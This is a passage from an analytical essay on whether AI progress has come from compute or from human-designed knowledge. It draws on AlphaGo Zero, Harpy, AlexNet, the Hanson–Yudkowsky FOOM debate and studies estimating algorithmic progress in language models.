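The method that had worked in chess did not work well in Go. Go has far more legal moves in a typical position than chess, and nobody could write a good evaluation function, because the value of a group of stones can depend on fights all over the board. Early programs relied on patterns and rules taken from human players and remained weak. Learning from self-play did not solve the problem either. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) mentions two programs that used it, NeuroGo and RLGO. NeuroGo's network used Go concepts such as connection and territory, and RLGO learned values for every possible 3-by-3 pattern of stones. Both reached only a weak amateur level.

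Monte Carlo tree search changed this from 2006. It estimates the value of a position by playing many quick games from it to the end and averaging the results, so it needs no evaluation function. As results come in, the program plays more of its games from the moves that are doing well, while still trying some of the others. Programs that used this method reached a strong amateur level. They also used substantial hand-written knowledge to guide both the quick games and the choice of moves to explore.

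Sutton says that the human-knowledge approach to Go became irrelevant "once search was applied effectively at scale". More compute had become available every year, but researchers could not apply search effectively until they had a new idea, a form of search that could turn the extra compute into better play.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. One network learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play, and another learned to predict the winner. This version, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss, followed in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero then trained without human games. The table gives Silver and colleagues' ratings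 for the four programs at five seconds a move, and for AlphaGo Zero's network without any search.

| Program | Human games in training | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, to start with | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days of training) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | No | Not given | 3,055 |

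Search was still worth over 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero, so the network had not made calculation unnecessary.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained

AlphaGo Zero used search inside its training as well as in play. The procedure, from the AlphaZero team's earlier paper on Go, ran as follows:

1. The network starts with random parameters. It takes in the stones on the board and the recent history, and produces a probability *p* for every move and a value *v*, its estimate of who will win.
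2. Before each move of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows a path down the tree of possible moves, at each point taking the move with the highest value of *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N*<sub>total</sub> / (1 + *N*). Here *Q* is the average result of that move so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *N* is how often the search has tried it, *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that controls exploration.
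3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. Moves that the network likes get early attention, but they lose it if their results are poor.
4. The program records how often the search tried each move, as a set of proportions *π*. For the first 30 moves of the game it picks moves at random in these proportions, which gives variety, and after that it plays the most-tried move.
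5. At the end of the game, the rules decide the winner. The program stores every position with its *π* and the result *z*, which is +1 or −1.
6. Training adjusts the parameters θ on positions from the latest 500,000 games, so as to reduce the loss (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *k*‖θ‖². The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third, with a small constant *k*, keeps the parameters from growing too large.
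7. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the production of games.

The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger and gives the network better moves to imitate.

The smaller of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 at the end of that run. The larger run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, after which AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

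DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted expert moves more accurately than the self-taught player, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. As Sutton's account predicts, human knowledge helped at first, but self-play then produced better results.

### Four TPUs and the cost of self-play

AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs. That figure covers only play, not training, so the program seems to need little compute when people quote it on its own, as they sometimes do. Yudkowsky does this in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, where he counts the program as evidence for his side against Hanson.

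Training AlphaGo Zero took far more computation than playing a game with it. The paper does not report how many machines produced the training games, but *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates the number. At about 211 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, 4.9 million games would take one machine 414 million seconds, or about 13 years. Finishing in three days would take about 1,595 machines with four TPUs each, or 6,380 TPUs. The essay estimates that repeating this would cost nearly $3 million at 2018 rental rates. The same amount of TPU time would have let the finished program play about 57,000 games with two hours of thinking time each.

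Nearly all of this compute went into producing data. At 1,600 simulations a move, the three-day run needed around 1.65 trillion evaluations by the network. The training steps used 1.4 billion positions, and training on each position takes about as much arithmetic as three evaluations, because the program also has to compute how to change the parameters. Self-play took nearly 400 times as much arithmetic as training on the games it produced. Silver and colleagues write that learning without human examples needs "just a few more hours to train" than learning from human games. That may be right in hours, but the human games already existed, and self-play needed thousands of chips to replace them.

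OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about 300,000 times that of AlexNet, the 2012 vision network. That is around 1.4 × 10²³ operations, and GPT-3 used only about 50% more three years later.

AlphaGo Zero's success came from network design as well as compute. DeepMind compared its network with the older design from AlphaGo Lee, training both on the same games and using the same search. Switching to a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added around 600 more. Together these gains nearly equal the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero in the table, though they may not add up as neatly in other conditions. Neither change added any knowledge of Go, and residual networks came from image recognition.

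The program also kept built-in knowledge of the rules, the grid and the board's symmetry, meaning that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing. AlphaZero later dropped the symmetry, because chess does not have it, but still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40.

### Harpy and the rise of hidden Markov models

Sutton describes a speech recognition competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Some methods used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which "did much more computation", beat them.

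DARPA's program ran from 1971 to 1976 and aimed for a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The winner, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, handled 1,011 words and understood about 95% of test sentences, which were requests for documents. Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, got about 90%. The two other finalists got 44% and 24%, but their grammars allowed several times as many words at each point in a sentence, so Harpy's lead over them looks bigger than it was.

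Harpy fits neither side of Sutton's contrast well. People wrote its grammar and much of its information about pronunciation and how words run together. The program compiled all this into a single network of about 15,000 states, in which every path was a permitted sentence. It used beam search to look for the path that best matched the sound, following many paths at once but dropping those that fell too far behind the best. Harpy also involved some learning, because its templates for recognizing individual sounds came partly from recordings.

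The idea of a single network came from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system by James Baker that used a hidden Markov model. Bruce Lowerre, who built Harpy, removed Dragon's probabilities for moving from one state to the next and used beam search to avoid examining every state. Harpy won the competition using about 28 million computer instructions for each second of speech, around a third as many as Hearsay-II, its closest rival. Harpy's win still supports Sutton in one respect, since a uniform search beat Hearsay-II's more elaborate arrangement, in which separate expert modules proposed and revised guesses on a shared board.

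The victory of statistics that Sutton has in mind mostly came later, and from work outside the competition. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the product of a sequence of hidden states, roughly the sounds the speaker intends. Each state has certain probabilities of leading to the next one and of producing particular acoustic measurements. The recognizer looks for the word sequence with the highest value of

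P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The hidden Markov model supplies the first factor on the right. A separate language model supplies the second, the prior probability of the words. Training sets the probabilities from recordings and text, so more data and compute can improve both factors without anyone writing new rules.

Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed this approach through the 1970s, and Baker joined the group after his work on Dragon. By the mid-1980s, IBM's Tangora system could take dictation with a vocabulary of 20,000 words if the speaker paused between them. In the late 1980s, Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx system at Carnegie Mellon used hidden Markov models to recognize about a thousand words in continuous speech. It worked for speakers who were not in its training data, whereas Harpy had needed sample sentences from each speaker. These systems still used hand-written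 pronunciation dictionaries and hand-designed acoustic measurements.

Neural networks then took over more of the work of speech recognition. OpenAI estimates that training Deep Speech 2, a 2015 system from the Chinese company Baidu, on 12,000 hours of recordings took 2.1 to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 50 times as many as training AlexNet. The developers of Deep Speech 2 also dropped the pronunciation dictionary. The trend over forty years matches Sutton's description, although the competition he starts with is a poor example of it.

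### AlexNet and the use of convolution

Sutton names three older approaches to computer vision: looking for edges, describing objects as "generalized cylinders", and SIFT features. A generalized cylinder is a solid made by moving a cross-section along an axis, so a person's arm is roughly a circle moved along a line. SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the surroundings of each with 128 numbers. These record how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid. People designed all three approaches, but around 2010 most leading systems also had a component that learned to assign labels from features such as SIFT. So the disagreement was over whether a program should learn the features as well.

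AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned its features from data. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs trained on 1.2 million examples and then had to label photographs from 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet got 15.3% wrong, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, got 26.2% wrong. That gap was much larger than the few percentage points the field had gained in a good year.

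AlexNet used very little compute by later standards. It trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. OpenAI estimates the total at about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and gets nearly the same figure whether it calculates from the hardware or from the network's structure. Training on graphics cards was still uncommon, so the advance came partly from compute that researchers could have bought but mostly did not know how to use.

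Convolution remained built in. The network's first layer has 96 filters, each of which covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colors, so it has 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 weights. Convolution applies these same weights at 55 × 55 positions across the image. If every position had its own weights, the layer would need about 105 million, more than the 60 million parameters of the whole network, and it would have to learn to recognize the same edge separately in thousands of places.

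The designers also built in some invariance by training on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. Even convolution may not last, since later networks called vision transformers do without most of it.

Convolutional networks were also much older than this success. Silver and colleagues trace the idea to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, 32 years before there was enough compute and labeled data to show what it could do at this scale. Anyone who judged the idea in 1995 by its results on large photographs would have badly underrated it.

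### Ideas and untried designs

Over decades, people in all four fields wrote less and less of what the best programs knew about their task, and the programs used more compute to learn it. This trend counts against the hope that a few clever researchers could write down what an intelligent system needs to know. It also makes it seem less likely that AGI could be trained with very little compute, but it doesn't count against the code being short.

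We cannot tell from these histories how many key ideas the winners needed. One could describe AlphaGo Zero as one idea, that a network should learn from its own search, or count tree search, convolution, residual connections, the merged network and self-play separately. We also cannot judge how important the ideas were from the amount of compute used. OpenAI says of its own figures that "massive compute is certainly not a requirement to produce important results", and one of its examples is the paper that introduced the transformer. The training in that paper took only about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet.

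Case histories also compare only the designs that somebody built. In 2017 the AlphaZero team could fairly say that, despite decades of attempts, engines combining neural networks with alpha-beta search had never been able to compete with those using fast, hand-written evaluation functions. Less than three years later, Stockfish's developers adopted such a combination from shogi, which made the engine about 90 rating points stronger on the same ordinary processors. The network was fast enough because a typical chess move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again.

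## Forecasts from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate checked against events

Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of their debate before AlexNet, so we can check their arguments as forecasts, whereas Sutton wrote his history after the results were in. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was trying to make forecasts that could be scored, though. In a comment on some old predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Hanson said that to score forecasts one really wants a probability for each item and another person's forecast of the same items. He and Yudkowsky disagree on enough points to meet the second requirement, but they seldom give probabilities.

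### How 1a3orn scored the debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, 1a3orn tried to score the debate's forecasts. Someone judging a public figure's predictions can pick out the best or worst, and often has nothing to compare them with. To limit both problems, 1a3orn used only the 700-page collection of the debate and compared the two men with each other. The post gives page numbers and covers only claims on which the 15 years or so after the debate produced strong evidence, mostly claims that appear several times in the text. For each one, 1a3orn asked whose view made what happened more surprising.

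| Topic | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Deep insights into it decide who wins, and AI designs stay incompatible | It matters less than content, and designs converge on a standard | Hanson, on shared designs |
| Content | The right architecture can quickly replace what people have accumulated | An AI needs a vast stock of it | Yudkowsky on Cyc, otherwise unclear |
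| Hardware | Algorithms matter far more | AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough | Hanson |
| Insights needed | About ten | A few large ones and thousands of small ones | Depends on the reading, leaning to Hanson |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson probably did a little better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. One of Yudkowsky's successes has little to do with compactness. He expected AI to arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer, while Hanson thought brain copying was slightly more likely to come first.

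The number of insights mattered to both Hanson and Yudkowsky because it affects how far one team can get ahead. Hanson listed "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, among the things that let one competitor beat the rest by a wide margin. He thought AI was not like that, and gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had planned for his team to use its tools to build better tools, much as a seed AI would, but he lost most of his funding a few years after the demonstration. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because he thought a few key insights would not have been enough.

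### Cyc and ordinary text

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. In December 2008, Hanson defended Lenat's view that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and said he would expect serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would still play chess. Cyc might still count and check some simple axioms, but he thought the rest of its knowledge was fake. Hanson objected that the same replacement would destroy Yudkowsky's own ability to hold a conversation. This is a fair criticism of the test, but later AI systems did not need Cyc's knowledge.

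In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) complained that Yudkowsky implied he had a good forecasting record without having much of one. In the comments, Zack Davis pointed out a more specific forecast by Hanson, who had expected AIs that could use Cyc "well before" AIs that could use random human writings. Large language models learned from ordinary writing, so this forecast was wrong. Davis also quoted Hanson's remark that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

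Hanson's position looks better in the exchange that followed that remark. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson answered that it does, but that its genes also guide which patterns it looks for, and that adults direct its attention and tell it many things. Yudkowsky said he imagined an AI in much the same way, with less built in at the start. Hanson replied that such an AI would not get very far unless it could "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models inherit this content by training on what people have written. Hanson was wrong to think that people would first have to put the content into a special form, but right that the most general systems would depend on it.

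Hanson was also too pessimistic about the speed of progress. He had asked researchers how far their fields had come toward human ability, and concluded that the rest might take centuries. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, said that her area had covered about 5% of the distance in 20 years, a pace at which the whole would take 400 years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, checked this in the comments under Jotto999's post by giving OpenAI's current model ten of the letter puzzles that Mitchell's field uses. It got nine right.

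### Shared designs, large teams and hardware

Yudkowsky expected AI systems to remain incompatible with one another. If two AIs both saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, he wrote, their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. Hanson compared AI to steam-powered cars and other early technologies, which vary widely until people learn what works and settle on a standard. 1a3orn judges Hanson's forecast more accurate, since neural networks, and transformers in particular, took over most of the field. An improvement to transformers now helps with speech, text and images. Researchers can also attach a vision network to a language model, or average the weights of two related networks and get a working network.

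Some commenters thought Yudkowsky was right about content. They said that averaging weights works only if the networks share a starting point and early training, and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch instead of reusing old ones. The objection is reasonable for learned knowledge, but it does not affect Hanson's success on converging designs. That success is awkward for both of them, because the standard design is fairly simple.

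Later events also count against the expectation that a small team might build AGI alone. Christiano argued in 2022 that AI development had turned into billion-dollar projects. Another commenter, habryka, answered that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3, and that in software a team of ten often beats a team of a thousand. Christiano thought the core teams were even smaller, but said that neither model was close to taking over the world. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on the contributor list for GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as counterevidence. The list, which includes people from legal and product management, is evidence about how much work such a system takes, but not about the length of its code.

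Hanson did best on hardware. He wrote that AI succeeds when falling costs let people "implement old methods more vigorously", and gave new architectures only a small share of the credit. 1a3orn considers this an almost exact description of how deep learning took off. From 2012 to 2020, the compute that developers spent on training runs doubled about every six months, and the added compute was nearly always key to the better results. 1a3orn considers Carmack's Keen Technologies frugal, but estimates that even the machines it buys would have beaten the best supercomputer of 2008.

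One commenter replied by comparing two scenarios, one in which today's chips were sent back to 2008 and one in which only the research papers were. The commenter thought people could have got a long way with the papers alone, because they had little use for so much hardware until they had the right algorithms. But the papers came from people who had the hardware to test their ideas. Another commenter noted that a trained language model can run on a laptop, which is closer to what Yudkowsky's desktop estimate was about. 1a3orn answered that models small enough for this were much weaker than the best ones and did not keep learning, and that a 2023 laptop is not equivalent to a 2008 desktop.

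Yudkowsky also held a view, which 1a3orn does not score, that bears on whether AGI's designers would understand it. In a post from the debate, he describes being asked whether he was using neural networks and answering "I think emphatically not." He then lists five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer that performs as many operations per second as the brain and run the most advanced neural network on it. He allowed that two of the others, copying a brain part by part and simulating evolution, would eventually work with enough resources, but he did not say this about the supercomputer plan, which is the closest of the five to what AI companies went on to do. He also wanted to understand an AI because nobody could otherwise predict what it would do, and the companies' success does not remove that reason.

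### The claims that are harder to score

Hanson and Yudkowsky explained human success differently. Yudkowsky said people outcompete other animals because of their brain architecture, even though the other species have had millions of years longer to adapt. Hanson said if someone gave a group of humans better brain architecture and isolated them in a forest, the rest of us would still beat them because we have everything society has built up.

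1a3orn thinks events do not clearly favor either of them on this. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, but 1a3orn contrasts it with DeepMind's StarCraft II player, which needed human games to get started, and OpenAI's Dota 2 player. The Dota 2 example is a mistake, since that program started from random parameters and learned by playing against itself. GPT-4 is better evidence for Hanson, because it trained on a large share of everything people have written. Its developers also had to work out the right mixture, such as how much of the text should be computer code. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists 18 authors for data, which is more than for architecture but fewer than for computing infrastructure. Which example matters more depends on whether AGI will resemble a language model or a game player, and 1a3orn was unsure.

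Yudkowsky has also claimed success on the question of simple architectures. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can still design cars. He meant that one complex architecture could cover many fields. GPT-3 turned out to have a simpler architecture than he had argued for and to generalize more widely, so he said that the outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his own position was.

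1a3orn searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The nearest passage says that a program able to do biology research as well as a person would need a whole mind behind it, which could then learn other jobs too. This predicts that the program would have broad abilities, but not that its design would be simple. Yudkowsky may have made the argument elsewhere or remembered the gist of several passages. But by his own account he had argued for complex architectures, so GPT-3's simplicity surprised him, even if he could welcome it. GPT-3 would have surprised Hanson more if he really expected each field to need its own training.

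Insights are similarly hard to count. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 through a hundred little things, which sounds like Hanson's view. A commenter objected that the main idea of the transformer was very simple, and that the first system to reach a new level usually contains many fixes that later prove unnecessary. If so, a count made soon after a breakthrough will be too high, though one made years later may be too low because people forget how many failed approaches the simple version helped them avoid.

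Davis warned that this kind of exercise is not a forecasting record. Someone who can defend a view can usually also explain why later events should not have surprised its supporters. A reviewer of 1a3orn's essay gave the example of astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that readers later take for correct predictions. Some of the debate's predictions are less open to this criticism than others. Hanson predicted the order in which two kinds of AI would appear, and they appeared in the opposite order. Whether "content" won is much more a matter of interpretation.

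### AlphaGo Zero and Hanson's test of complexity

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his position over Hanson's. A simple design had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead with one network, whereas Hanson had expected AI to need many components from many companies. Go programs had gone from hopeless against professionals to far better than them in about two years, without any program improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

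Yudkowsky expected the reply that Go is a closed system, where a program can learn everything from its own games. He asked anyone who made this reply to write down the assumption behind it, roughly that the real world contains knowledge that even a very fast AI could not quickly discover or absorb from people. GPT-3 later absorbed a great deal from people in a single training run. This was evidence against the assumption, although it also confirmed that people's knowledge was worth absorbing.

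Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero added one more simple, general tool to the many that programmers already had. Sorting algorithms and linear regression are also superhuman at what they do, and he had never claimed that the list of such tools was complete. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of these tools, and most of their difficulty lies in managing that complexity. He therefore thought that one more tool was weak evidence that a few could do most of the work in an economy. He said that the best evidence would be the complexity observed in systems that are both strong and broad, which arguably include the human brain and would include any artificial systems of that sort. In the meantime, people could study the broadest systems they had, even if these fell far short of AGI.

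This is a better test than a tally of old quotations, because Hanson stated it before GPT-3 existed. Its weakness is that he did not say how to measure complexity. In a 2020 comment on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote that much of the argument about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. By his account, OpenAI had trained an ordinary transformer with a lot of compute and beaten many specialized programs without training it for their tasks, then got much better results a year later by making the network bigger. Complexity hardly rose between the two models if it means the number of different parts and the ways they fit together, but it rose much more if it includes what the network has learned, since GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Hanson's talk of combining tools suggests the first measure, but his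 emphasis on content suggests the second.

Hardware can also make a simple design look better than it is. In the same comments, gjm had guessed that the best size of neural network for a chess program might be zero. Within two months, AlphaZero beat Stockfish. gjm then estimated that AlphaZero had used about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, and that Stockfish could have gained about 240 Elo points with that much hardware, which was more than the margin of its defeat. The result therefore didn't refute the guess. Adding a neural network to Stockfish in 2020 did refute it, because the network made the program stronger on the same processors.

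### Compute and the limits of researchers

Yudkowsky told Ngo that recent AI results had come from people using huge amounts of compute, and that if AGI came soon, it would probably come the same way. But he attributed this to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". On this view, a mind could still run on a 2008 desktop computer, but nobody is clever enough to write the program.

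The reply does not make Yudkowsky's expectation of how AI would arrive any more accurate, because that expectation had to account for how clever the researchers would be. He knew in 2008 that they would be human, and he hoped to be one of them.

The reply is hard to test. A mathematical proof that general intelligence needs a certain amount of arithmetic would count against it, but nobody has one. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* offers some practical evidence from video games. Each time new graphics hardware came out, programmers such as Carmack soon got nearly all the performance out of it. The old Atari consoles reached their limit long ago, and no engineer will ever make one run a modern game engine. If human limits were the main obstacle, programmers should still be finding large, surprising gains on old machines.

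Stockfish's late improvement on ordinary processors suggests that they sometimes do. Graphics programmers also know what picture they want, while nobody knows what the program for a mind looks like. The video game evidence makes it less plausible that a 1996 desktop computer could hold a mind, but it is far from settling the question.

Since the reply is that human researchers are to blame, a more direct test would be for AI systems clearly better than people at inventing algorithms to work on this problem for a long time. If the best systems still needed a data center after that, the reply would be hard to defend. If they needed only an ordinary computer, Yudkowsky would be right. Without such a test, the reply is compatible with any amount of compute that companies might use.

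1a3orn reads Yudkowsky's call for an international ban on very large GPU clusters as a sign that he has changed his mind. 1a3orn argues that someone who thought algorithms were the key would not want such a ban, because it would turn researchers' attention to algorithms. But if researchers are as limited as Yudkowsky says, taking away their hardware would slow them down, so the policy fits his reply quite well.

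In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed what should change the minds of people who think resources matter more than clever ideas. EfficientZero had just learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play, and by one estimate its closest predecessor needed about four times as much. Yudkowsky thought such a jump might refute Christiano's view that sudden leaps are rare where many people are competing for a valuable result. Christiano answered that few people had worked on the problem and that earlier years had probably also brought gains of two to four times. He said he would be really surprised if the Atari paper proved crucial to making robots work, since much larger and better-funded teams were already trying. He also thought that combining methods in this way used more compute to save playing time, so EfficientZero was evidence for the value of clever design but not for the hope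 of running AI on less hardware.

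## Statistical studies of how much progress came from computing power

Yudkowsky argued that compute succeeded because researchers are not clever enough to do without it. Nobody can measure what cleverer researchers would have achieved, but several groups have tried to measure how much progress came from more compute and how much from better methods.

### Separating compute from better methods

One approach is to choose a fixed level of performance and track how much compute people needed to reach it each year. Another is to use regression to fit a line relating the performance of many programs to the compute they used, then attribute the remaining variation to other causes.

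Suppose a program trained with 100 units of compute scores 50 on some test, and the same method would need 1,000 units to score 60. Two years later, somebody scores 60 with a better method and 400 units. The old method would have needed ten times its original compute to make that improvement. Extra compute contributed a factor of 4 and the better method a factor of 2.5, since 4 × 2.5 = 10. Because the factors multiply, we compare their logarithms, which attributes about 60% of the gain to compute and about 40% to the method. If the new method reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale, it could have scored 50 with 40 units.

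This calculation needs the 1,000-unit figure for the old method, but usually nobody has run an old method with that much compute. A regression on the two programs that people built would attribute the entire ten-point gain to the fourfold increase in compute.

Where possible, it is better to run new software on old machines. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) describes such an experiment on SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. In that field, better methods and better hardware contributed about equally to progress over those two decades.

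### Compute in chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) used regression to fit a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power in five fields.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
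| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error in predicted temperature | 18 to 22 for each forecast length | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

In each field studied, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017.

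The percentages measure how closely performance followed compute, not how much of the progress was due to compute, so they support Sutton less strongly than they appear to. In the example of the two programs, compute would explain 100% of the variation. The chess and Go regressions have no separate term for better methods, so any software improvement that arrived along with faster machines counts toward compute. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to harness the computing power. In Go, the figure would include much of the benefit of Monte Carlo tree search.

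They defend the causal claim by citing experiments in the fields themselves. Weather forecasters, for example, can run a calculation for twice as long as usual and check whether the forecast improves. Such experiments are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't show how much of the historical improvement came from it.

Thompson and colleagues also cite a test which found that a modern chess program running on a single 100-megahertz processor from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level. Better software could therefore replace all 480 of Deep Blue's special chips, even though their regression attributes only 12% of the variation to everything except compute. But developers used much faster computers to write and test the modern program, so the test doesn't show that they could have developed it with so little compute.

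The results for proteins and oil are weaker. Only five of roughly 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information about compute. For oil, Thompson and colleagues dropped three of the four companies they had planned to study because the data were sparse or implausible. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold, which at 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase would raise its success rate by more than 200 points. The result is sensible only because the regression also subtracts 14 points a year for the exhaustion of easy sites, so the estimate for compute depends heavily on the estimate for geology.

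### How quickly language models have come to need less compute

Studies of language models mostly estimate algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown's earlier study of image recognition found that training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means the compute needed halved about every 15 months.

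In a 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It predicts a model's error on standard texts from its size, the amount of text it trained on and its publication date, with the date standing in for better methods. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, or fallen almost threefold each year.

If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. That figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the data shows a gain that large. Actual compute grew about a millionfold, which on a logarithmic scale is slightly under two-thirds of the combined gain. By a second calculation, scaling accounts for 60–95% of the improvement. This method averages each cause's contribution over the different orders in which the causes could be added.

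The next estimate was about twice as fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. This gave them a single scale of capability, which they related to training compute as follows:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The estimates of *k* come from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

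Because the calculation divides by *k*, the result depends heavily on the value of *k*. A smaller *k* means that compute explains less of the improvement and methods explain more. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of about 4, and the Llama 3.1 family about 20. At fixed compute, better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for leading models whose compute was also growing. By that measure, methods contributed around half of recent progress, though the true value of the 0.3 estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

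The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of AI tests, it identifies the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed fell.

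| Study | What it estimates | Yearly fall in training compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5–64 times, with later data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of leading models | 6 times | 1–50 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most efficient methods at each date | 9 times | 3–40 times |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with a score someone has already reached | 16 times | 2–200 times, around the author's own guess of 20 |
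| MIRI, weighted average | The same | About 60 times | The same |

### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. The later estimates also capture some of the gains from post-training, in which developers tune the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers. Many recent models also reason at length before answering, which shifts some computation from training to use. Counting only training compute makes this shift look like a reduction in the compute needed.

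MIRI's figure is higher partly because catching up is easier than going first. Followers know that the result is possible and may know roughly how the leader got it. They can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of these estimates, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger language model's ability and took about 3% as much compute to train. The 3% leaves out the compute for the larger model, which DistilBERT was trained to imitate.

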